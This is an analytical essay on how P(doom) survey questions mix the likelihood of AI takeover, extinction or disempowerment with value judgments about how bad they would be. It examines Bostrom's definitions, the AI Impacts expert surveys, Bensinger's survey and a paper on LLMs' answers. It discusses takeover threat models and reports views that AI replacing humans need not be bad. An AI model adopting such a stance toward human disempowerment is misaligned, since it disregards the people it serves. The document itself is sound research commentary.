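# Survey and forecast questions that mix how likely an AI takeover is with how bad it would be

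## How one risk number can contain a value judgment

Surveys and forecasting exercises often ask how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to lead to a disaster for humanity. AI researchers, practised forecasters and members of the public have all answered, usually with a single percentage known informally as P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes P(doom) as a serious metric that researchers, policymakers and industry leaders now use. It has no agreed definition. The disasters people have in mind generally include human extinction, a permanent loss of human power and the collapse of civilization, but the mix varies from person to person.

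If a survey asks only how likely a "catastrophic" outcome is, a low percentage can mean that the respondent thinks AI takeover is unlikely or that they think it would not be bad. Someone who expects humans to stay in charge can honestly answer 1%. So can someone who expects machines to replace humans and regards that as a fine way for history to continue. The first person's answer is low because of a prediction, while the second person's is low because of a moral judgment, even though most people would find what they predict alarming.

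### The outcomes and the questions

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the future without humans having agreed to it. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to decide what happens to them and to the world. Humans may or may not survive in either case. A takeover disempowers humans, but they can also be disempowered without any seizure of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a route in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another because automated systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but humans could end up numerous and prosperous, still holding formal authority but with no realistic way to use it.

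Displacement is the most neutral of these terms. It means that AI replaces humans, by whatever route, as the main force that determines the future, whether or not that is good. If humanity voted to hand control of the world to AI, that would be displacement without takeover. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. It can also happen without a takeover, since a group of humans could use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone and leaves nothing in control.

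An event question, such as "How likely is it that AI kills all or almost all humans by 2100?", asks about something an observer could check, at least roughly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses an outcome of this sort, the killing of all or almost all humans. People could recognise that outcome without a moral theory. A value question, such as "If AI systems replaced humans, how bad would that be?", asks how good or bad something would be. A mixed question, such as "How likely is it that AI leads to an extremely bad outcome?", asks for the probability of an outcome that is defined, wholly or partly, by how bad it is. The large surveys of AI researchers use the phrase "extremely bad" in this way.

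The line between events and values is slightly blurry. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that calling a loss of human influence "existential" involves value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Still, two people with opposite feelings about a takeover could usually agree on whether one had occurred, but might not agree on whether something extremely bad had happened.

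### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of "existential catastrophe" is probably the most cited, uses the term more broadly than most people, who treat it as nearly a synonym for extinction. His early paper *Existential Risks* describes outcomes that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives a fuller definition, in which an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a "permanent and drastic" loss of its potential for "desirable future development".

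"Desirable" is openly evaluative, because judging whether a future has lost its potential for desirable development requires knowing what is worth desiring. "Drastic" depends on the same judgment, because it refers to how much of the desirable future is lost. "Premature" is not evaluative, though it sounds that way. Bostrom defines it as before technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum.

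Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, and in permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. He defines these two by descriptive criteria. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that it realizes only a small part of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them. He defines these two normatively, and concludes that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion". He compares it to "democracy", since a jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but classifying some other cases requires a moral judgment.

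Whether AI replacing humans counts as an existential catastrophe depends on a value judgment. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Machines that killed every human and went on to build an advanced civilization would fit that definition, so their victory would not be "human extinction" in his sense. He discusses machines replacing biological intelligence under "flawed realization", another of his classes of existential catastrophe. His example is a very wealthy world of machines without consciousness, where arguably nobody exists to enjoy the wealth. If the machines had rich conscious lives, the same events might not count as flawed realization. A respondent who has read Bostrom closely and expects AI systems to flourish could therefore believe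 that every human will die and still report a low probability of existential catastrophe without misusing the term.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) reaches a similar position by surveying possible definitions. She writes that if artificial intelligence replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans morally special. Even replacement by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe if that AI went on to create many other beings with good lives. She also notes that philosophers dispute whether extinction itself would be very bad, or bad at all. Some give far more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, and others hold that humans harm other species so much that the world would be better off without them.

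One remedy would be to define the catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, but Greaves is unconvinced. People with different moral views would then agree on which events count and disagree on how bad they are, whereas with an evaluative definition they would agree on how bad a catastrophe is and disagree on which events count. She finds neither kind of definition clearly better for discussion. She adds that the one descriptive definition in use, premature extinction, is too narrow because it leaves out futures such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Both points seem right for a philosophical conversation, in which people can ask each other what they mean. But survey organisers add up and compare answers from people who never speak to each other, and the comparison makes sense only if the answers are about the same thing.

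### The arithmetic of a mixed answer

Suppose a respondent divides the future into outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Let pᵢ be the probability she gives to outcome i, vᵢ her rating of how good that outcome would be, and L the line below which she calls an outcome "extremely bad". Her answer R to the mixed question is then

R = the sum of pᵢ over every outcome i for which vᵢ < L

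The outcomes must be mutually exclusive, or the sum counts some futures twice. Sienicki and Sienicki list three endpoints that can overlap (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment), so they treat the overall risk as the probability of at least one of them, not the sum of the three probabilities. More importantly here, the respondent supplies the probabilities, the ratings and the line, while the survey writer supplies only a phrase.

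Suppose four people, Ada, Ben, Carla and Dev, agree completely on how likely each outcome is. They give an 80% chance that humans keep control, a 15% chance that AI takes over and leaves humans alive but powerless, and a 5% chance that AI takes over and humans die. The 80% includes 10 percentage points for futures in which a single human dictator rules permanently.

| Outcome | Shared forecast | Ada | Ben | Carla | Dev |
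|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control, no dictator | 70% | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| Humans keep control, permanent dictator | 10% | not extremely bad | not extremely bad | not extremely bad | extremely bad |
| Takeover, humans alive but powerless | 15% | extremely bad | not extremely bad | not extremely bad | extremely bad |
| Takeover, humans dead | 5% | extremely bad | extremely bad | not extremely bad | extremely bad |
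| Answer to the mixed question | | 20% | 5% | 0% | 30% |

Ada thinks any takeover would be extremely bad. Ben thinks a takeover would be bad only if it killed people, perhaps because he imagines that powerless humans could live comfortably. Carla does not mind a takeover, whether or not it kills people. She is an indifferent respondent, someone who would not consider the replacement of humans by AI bad, at least under some conditions. Some people who work on AI hold this view. Dev agrees with Ada about takeover and also thinks that humans can ruin the future even if AI never takes over.

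Values can therefore raise the number as well as lower it, even for reasons opposite to Dev's. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who took that seriously could count a future in which unchanged humans keep control forever as a disaster.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, has published a forecast with a gap like Dev's. According to the Effective Altruism Forum page *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he put the chance of AI takeover at 22% and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The difference consists of 9 points for extinction without takeover and 15 points for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. A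 commenter on the page objected that some of these futures are hard to classify. For example, if one immortal human held all political power with the help of AI, things would clearly not be going well, but whether they were irreversibly bad would depend on many other questions.

A respondent can also be unsure whether an outcome is bad enough to include. Bostrom allows for this by counting as existential risks some situations in which we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. The formula then gives the outcome a weight between 0 and 1. If Ben were evenly split on whether a comfortable, powerless humanity is extremely bad, he would answer 5% plus half of 15%, or 12.5%. Someone certain that AI will replace humans could answer 50% purely because they are evenly split on whether that is a catastrophe.

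Values can move a respondent's answer by at most the probability the respondent gives to outcomes that people judge differently. If all four had thought takeover only 0.1% likely, Ada and Carla would have differed by a tenth of a percentage point, and the wording would not be a concern. The problem grows with the probability of takeover, so it is largest for the respondents whose forecasts a reader would most want to know.

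There is some evidence that differences in values usually do not drive disagreement about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises by type and paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments to find where each pair disagreed. On existential risk, evaluations made up 11.1% of the root disagreements, meaning those that settling some other point would not resolve. Claims about causes made up 40.1% and forecasts 25.7%. Most prominent optimists therefore seem to expect a different outcome than pessimists do.

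That is a reason to doubt that low risk numbers mostly reflect indifference. The wording can still mislead, because these figures are shares of disagreements, not percentage points of risk, and one difference in values is enough to take Ada's 20% down to Carla's 0%. The same study found that speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. An analyst can try to reconstruct a missing premise from the rest of the argument on a podcast, but not from a survey answer of "0%", which comes without an argument.

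### What a reader loses

Readers can't recover the forecast from R alone. Ben's 5% could also have come from someone who shares Ada's values but thinks takeover is a quarter as likely as she does. Nathan Barnard makes a related point in the forum post *Taboo P(doom)*. Two people can have the same P(doom) while one imagines AI taking humans apart for their atoms and the other imagines a slow disempowerment in which no one dies and everyone lives well. The two threats probably call for different measures. A commenter on the post proposed sorting outcomes by whether humans go extinct and, separately, by whether the future contains much of value, which would at least separate the event from the value judgment.

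Pooling the answers makes the problem worse. The median of the four answers in the example is 12.5%, which doesn't match any respondent's probability for any outcome. The spread from 0% to 30% looks like deep disagreement about the future, even though all four people make the same forecast. Answers can also change over time while forecasts stay the same. If Ada adopted Ben's view of powerless humans, her answer would fall from 20% to 5%, and a newspaper could report that experts had become less worried about takeover.

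A mixed number also raises the question of whose values it should include. Bostrom points out that talking about risk presupposes some standard of evaluation, and that when advising a particular decision maker, that person's own preferences may be the appropriate standard. A government that consults AI researchers wants their knowledge of what AI might do. It has no obvious reason to adopt their views on whether humanity is worth keeping, but it can't separate the two in a mixed answer. A minister who takes Carla's 0% as a forecast will conclude that she expects humans to stay in charge, when she actually thinks there is a 20% chance that they won't and a 5% chance that they will all be dead.

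## The large surveys of AI researchers

Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran one of the first surveys to put such a question to AI experts, in 2012 and 2013, and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They contacted 549 people, including participants in conferences on AI theory, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

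Respondents gave the bottom category an average probability of 18%. The average was 24% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among the most-cited authors.

Both halves of the bottom label require a value judgment. A respondent who expected machines to replace humans and then flourish could have counted that future as "extremely good" and cited Bostrom's definition in support.

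AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, used the same five categories in its own surveys but changed the wording in brackets to "e.g. human extinction". In 2016 and 2022, it invited researchers who had recently published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, it added four more publication venues.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
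| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the 2023 results in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version that has the same title and also covers 2022.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 page answering criticisms of the method. They were still unpublished in March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction market on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), promised to extend its deadline. The latest available results therefore date from October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

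*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result can't be used to update the 5%, because whether someone wants a slowdown depends on what they expect AI to do, how much they value its benefits and whether they think a slowdown would work.

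### The five-category question

The AI Impacts question starts from "high-level machine intelligence", which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents assume that such machines will exist at some point. They then say how "positive or negative" they expect the overall impact to be "on humanity, in the long run", by giving each category a probability so that the five add up to 100%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these results for the 2,704 people who answered:

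| Long-run impact on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% |

The 5% is conditional on machines reaching this level. Even respondents who doubted that this would ever happen had to assume it, so the figure is not a forecast that AI will turn out extremely badly. For someone who thought there was a 50% chance of such machines ever existing, a 5% answer would mean a 2.5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from them.

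Answers also varied widely around the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, while 25% gave it zero. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, though one respondent in ten still gave at least 25%. That year, 58% of all respondents gave at least 5%, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field, so the median for the more experienced group was below 5%.

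A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, used the same labels. Its 524 participants were all researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Medians from surveys of similar researchers on a similar scale can therefore differ by a factor of two or more.

The quarter who answered zero in 2022 are the hardest to interpret. Some presumably thought an extremely bad outcome was practically impossible. Others may have rounded down. Grace writes in the FAQ that she wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for small fractions of a percent. Still others may have expected AI to replace humans and not minded, though a few such people would barely change the median.

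### What the wording rules out

Carla, the indifferent respondent in the earlier example, gave a 5% chance to a takeover that kills everyone and 15% to one that leaves humans powerless, but answered 0% to a bare question about "extremely bad" outcomes. She would find it harder to answer 0% here.

One obstacle is the phrase "on humanity", which makes the question about how good or bad the impact is for humanity, not for the universe or from an impartial point of view. Someone can welcome a company's bankruptcy and still agree that it was bad for the company. Similarly, Carla could think the world loses nothing when machines replace humans and still accept that extinction would be extremely bad for the humans.

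This protection is weaker than it looks, because respondents could have read "humanity" to include machines. Grace and colleagues head their discussion of the results with a question about how good or bad the machines will be "for humans", but the word respondents saw was "humanity". In Bostrom's sense, that word could include machines, and some people who welcome AI successors regard them as humanity's descendants. The words "in the long run" make that reading easier, because few people expect the humanity of the very distant future to look like today's.

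The bigger obstacle is the example in brackets, which already places human extinction in the bottom category. To answer 0% while expecting a 5% chance of extinction, Carla would have to ignore the example or read it as covering only extinctions that leave nothing good behind. Respondents do skim, but if Carla reads the question carefully, she should answer at least 5%. She could still leave out the other 15%, because the example doesn't establish whether outcomes with powerless survivors belong in the same category.

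The bracket also affects people who are not indifferent. It suggests how bad an outcome must be to count as extremely bad, and that standard is high for anyone who sees extinction as about the worst thing that could happen. Dev, who counted a permanent human dictatorship as extremely bad, might decide from the example that a dictatorship belongs under "on balance bad" because it is better than everyone's death. His answer would then fall from 30% to 20% without any change in his forecast. Since the three AI Impacts surveys all used the same bracket, nobody can tell from them how often this happened.

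The question still mixes likelihood with badness, but less than the phrase "extremely bad" suggests when a newspaper quotes it alone. An indifferent respondent could hardly leave extinction out of their answer, though they could easily leave out disempowerment.

### Naming extinction and disempowerment

Grace was unsure what respondents had in mind when they gave a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. The question's example, which began with "e.g.", left unclear what else belonged in the category. AI Impacts therefore added a second kind of question in 2022, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace explains in the FAQ that she made it broader than extinction because she cared about scenarios that effectively end humanity, including ones with survivors.

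AI Impacts used two versions of the question in 2022 and three in 2023, and showed each respondent one at random. The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they included a deadline.

| Cause named | Year | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
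| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These are much closer to event questions. "Human extinction" is an event, and "permanent" is descriptive, though permanence would take a long time to confirm. "Similarly" and "severe" are the problem, because the question doesn't define what makes a loss of power as severe as extinction.

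One natural way to judge severity is by how much power humans lose. Dead people have none, so disempowerment would be similarly severe if humans lost nearly all influence over their future, however pleasant their lives were. Another is by how much harm humans suffer. A comfortable but powerless humanity is far better off than a dead one, so its disempowerment wouldn't count as similarly severe. Ben, who minded a takeover only if it killed people, would answer 20% by the first standard and 5% by the second. Respondents also have to decide whether people who willingly hand over power have been disempowered, and whether "the human species" has been disempowered if a small group of humans keeps control with the help of AI.

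Even so, the new wording removes much of the variation in the earlier example. The answers there ran from 0% to 30%, and now they would fall between 5% and 20%. Carla has to report at least 5%, because the question explicitly includes extinction and doesn't require her to judge whether it would be bad. Dev can't easily include his dictator, because a human would still be in charge. But this means the wording excludes a permanent human tyranny, which is the kind of omission Greaves objected to in purely descriptive definitions.

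### Why the narrower question got a higher answer

In both years, the median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe from loss of control and 5% for a catastrophe from AI advances in general. The first probability can't exceed the second, because if humans fail to control an AI system and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused human extinction.

Each respondent saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have had similar views, and the order of the medians still needs an explanation.

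Much of the answer lies in how medians behave when people use round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who saw the loss-of-control version. If few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes one half. A difference of about four percentage points in the share of respondents was enough to double the headline figure. (The text of the preprint describes these people as giving "greater than" 10%, while its figure says 10% or higher. The figure must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.)

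The means give a steadier comparison. In 2023 they were 19.4% and 16.2%, a difference of 3.2 points. The standard deviations and sample sizes that Grace and colleagues report imply a standard error for this difference of

√(26² / 661 + 23² / 1,321) ≈ 1.2 points

so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, though with such small groups that it could be luck. There does seem to be a real effect of wording, but it is much smaller than a doubling.

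Psychologists have long known that a scenario can seem more likely once it includes a cause, even though an added detail can't make it more likely. The phrase "human inability to control" AI suggests how extinction could happen, while "future AI advances" does not. The grammar may also have led some people to read the question as asking how likely extinction would be once humans had lost control, and that probability could reasonably be higher.

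Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean answer by only 1.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps researchers think nearly all the risk falls within that period, or perhaps many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

These differences have nothing to do with values, but they show how far the answers can move for other reasons. If changing the cause named in the question can move the median from 5% to 10%, a gap of that size between two surveys is weak evidence that the respondents disagree about anything, including whether AI replacing humans would be bad.

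### Did "extremely bad" mean extinction?

Grace and colleagues note that the medians for the extinction questions, 5% or 10%, were close to the 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes. They write that this "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment. They are right to hedge, because similar medians are weak evidence about how individuals read the questions.

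Suppose three researchers give "extremely bad" outcomes probabilities of 0%, 5% and 20%, and, in the same order, give extinction or disempowerment 20%, 5% and 0%. Both medians are 5%, but only the second researcher treated the questions as equivalent. The first thinks humans may well lose power and doesn't mind. The third fears a permanent human dictatorship and doubts that AI will ever escape control.

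The means fit the inference less well than the medians do. If a respondent thinks that extinction and severe disempowerment are both extremely bad, her answer for "extremely bad" should be at least as high as her answer for those two outcomes, since it covers them and perhaps others. But in 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the means for the extinction questions were between 14.4% and 19.4%. Likewise, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, while between 41% and 51% did so for the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues describe the "extremely bad" share as comparable to the others but somewhat lower, which is fair, but the means are quite far apart.

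The gap has at least three possible explanations, and only the first involves values. Some respondents may have thought disempowerment likely but not extremely bad, as Ben and Carla would. The format may also have mattered, because people who must divide 100% among five boxes, four of them for outcomes short of the worst, may spread their probability and leave little for the last box, whereas a single empty box makes it easy to write 50%. The condition in the five-category question may also have contributed, because a disaster caused by weaker AI before machines could do every task would count towards extinction but not towards the impact of high-level machine intelligence.

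The change over time also suggests that the two questions don't measure the same thing. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. The 2022 extinction figure is based on only 149 answers, so the survey could have missed a small fall, but probably not one of five points.

Grace and colleagues base their inference on group figures, but comparing each person's own answers would be a better test. Everyone who completed the survey saw the five-category question and one of the extinction questions. In 2023 at least 2,500 people must have answered both, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses. For each person, an analyst could subtract the probability given for extinction or disempowerment from the probability given for "extremely bad". A clearly positive result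 would suggest that the person had other disasters in mind. If the result were clearly negative, the person either didn't count some disempowerment as extremely bad or answered carelessly. The most interesting respondents would be those who gave "extremely bad" a zero but gave extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability.

The comparison would put a rough upper limit on the number of indifferent respondents among people who answered honestly and read both questions literally. It would not identify them with certainty, because the five-box format could produce some of the same differences. It could also show whether the medians are close because people gave the same answer twice or because differences between their two answers cancel out across the group.

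Grace is more cautious in the FAQ than in the papers. She says one of the survey's main limitations is that it's unclear which extremely bad outcomes researchers imagine, or how much of their probability is for literal extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that this fraction is low, because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and the AI researchers she has come across often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. She warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

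The 2023 abstract blurs this distinction somewhat by using one phrase about badness for both kinds of question. It says that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". The 38% comes from the question about how good or bad the impact would be. The rest of the range comes from the questions about extinction and disempowerment, which didn't ask respondents to judge how bad those outcomes would be.

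### The criticisms and the replies

In January 2024, many newspapers shortened the results to say that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how the survey framed its questions and of AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people prioritize AI risk. Other critics said that few people had answered the extinction questions, that the response rate was low and that worried researchers were more likely to take part.

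AI Impacts convincingly answers the complaint about missing responses. Each extinction question had far fewer answers than the survey had respondents because of the random assignment, not because people refused. About 95% of respondents answered one version, and 97% answered the five-category question. Grace also considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% of respondents quit early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. Both medians would still be 5%.

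Grace is nearly as convincing on who took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and respondents received $50. The 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey this large. She concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to reply, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Some groups replied less often. Women took part at about two thirds of the base rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted.

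Her reply on funding is weaker. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it. This addresses the suspicion that AI Impacts adjusted its results for money, but not the milder suspicion that people who already think in terms of existential risk will write questions in those terms. Her best evidence against the milder suspicion is that half of the respondents saw questions on everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

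A further objection is that people who write 5% may mean something much smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that members of one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that the theory can't easily explain the many respondents who wrote 10% or 50%. Her argument works against the claim that 5% stands for a minuscule number, but less well against the possibility that people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning". Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed where it had been since 2016.

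Almost all of these criticisms and replies are about whose answers AI Impacts collected and how seriously to take them. Even if the sample were perfectly representative and the forecasters careful, a reader would still be unsure how many of them thought human disempowerment would be extremely bad.

### Asking researchers what worries them

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, published the team's article on its site as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". Team members sorted thousands of written answers by hand, after experimenting with automated methods. Existential risk was the top concern for only 3% of respondents.

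The result does not fully support that conclusion. The question allowed each person only one greatest worry, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still worry most about misinformation, because it is already here and they may feel able to do something about it. People also answer an open question with what comes to mind first. A 3% share of greatest worries is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

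The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked 1,345 researchers to rate eleven scenarios separately, so nobody had to choose between them. For each scenario, at least 30% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. Misinformation still drew the most concern, at 86%. A scenario in which AI systems with bad goals gain great power and leave humans with less say in decisions ranked second to last in the share expressing extreme concern. Researchers seem to rank disempowerment low among their concerns whichever way the question is asked, but many more than 3% are concerned about it.

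Answers about worry also combine several judgments, arguably in a messier way than answers about "extremely bad" outcomes. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their data can't separate the two. Concern probably also depends on how soon the harm might come, whom it would affect and whether anyone else is dealing with it. A respondent who was certain that AI would replace humans but didn't mind would have no reason to name it as a worry. The five-category question at least specifies an impact on humanity and gives extinction as an example.

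The UCL team says its survey is valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for predicting what will happen. The sample also has problems. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and says the team was not transparent about how it chose whom to contact. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large.

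In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 36% of 327 participants agreed. The comparison gives everyone the same reference point, which "extremely bad" alone does not. Respondents still have to judge whether a future without human control would be as bad as a nuclear war, and how probable a catastrophe must be to count as "plausible".

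### The same wording, other respondents

Other researchers have since borrowed the 2023 question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper, reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers. Its main finding, the 10% in the title, is twice the median for human researchers but lower than their mean of 16.2%. It isn't an independent estimate, because the models' answers probably reflect published expert polls, including the 2023 survey, and their developers' training choices. The title also replaces "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with "existential risk", which is broader in Bostrom's sense.

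*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a much larger difference between human groups. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members answered an adapted version of the question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median fell in the 40–60% range. The adapted version added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges of probability instead of an empty box. The audience also answered more than two years after the AI researchers, and AI had advanced considerably in that time. But much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the risks of AI.

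## AI safety researchers' surveys and the phrase p(doom)

People who work on AI risk are as self-selected as the audience at an event about it, but most have spent years on the question, and they have surveyed each other. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. The recipients included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university centres.

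### A question that names no event

Bensinger asked twice how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been", naming a different cause each time.

| As a result of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | 20% | about 30% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | about 40% |

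One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. Answers also varied by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, the mean was 80% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, 21% among those at OpenAI, and 45% among those who named no employer. Without the MIRI respondents and those who named no employer, the median was 26%, so the MIRI respondents' pessimism explains only part of the high result.

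Both questions specify a cause, but they define the outcome as an amount of value. To answer, a respondent needs some theory of what makes a future valuable, including whether the lives of AI systems count and how much is lost if humans survive in small numbers. AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome and asked about the impact "on humanity", but Bensinger did neither. Carla, the indifferent respondent in the earlier example, could expect AI to kill everyone and still answer 0% consistently with the wording.

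Bensinger considered writing "existential risk" but worried that people would take it to mean extinction, or the loss of everything humanity could ever have. The phrase he chose avoids that misreading but is ambiguous in another way. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, called it confusing because it could describe either a future far better than the present that might have been better still, or one in which "we destroy the world". This respondent chose an answer between the two readings, and said it would have been lower if only the second kind of future counted. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, but added that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

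In the comments under the results, a reader asked whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been would be a success on the relative reading but might be a disaster on the absolute one, because 0.1% of an astronomically large amount of value is still astronomically large. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative loss. He pointed to the word "overall" and to the wording's similarity to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and said no respondent had raised this confusion.

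That left open how large the loss had to be. Bensinger thought that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The reader thought some people would call a future with 90% of its possible value a win. Another commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe. Suppose two respondents agree that AI has a 10% chance of destroying everything of value and a 30% chance of leaving a future 80% as good as it could have been. A respondent using Bensinger's threshold would answer 40%, and one using Ord's would answer 10%.

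Bensinger conceded that he would probably name a percentage if he ran the survey again. He also argued that the threshold hardly matters to anyone who thinks a failure with advanced AI would nearly always destroy at least 98% of the future's value. This is true, but it means the question works best for people who hold that view. Those who expect an outcome in between, such as humans and AI systems dividing up the universe, have to guess the threshold.

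At about the same time, another team surveyed 75 people from overlapping organisations and gave them Bostrom's full definition. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. That question covered misuse of AI as well as accidents, so the answers should have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey, but they were lower.

The difference probably has little to do with values, because both surveys asked about much the same kind of loss. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The other survey also used a multiple-choice list instead of Bensinger's empty box, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

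### Extinction or disempowerment before 2100

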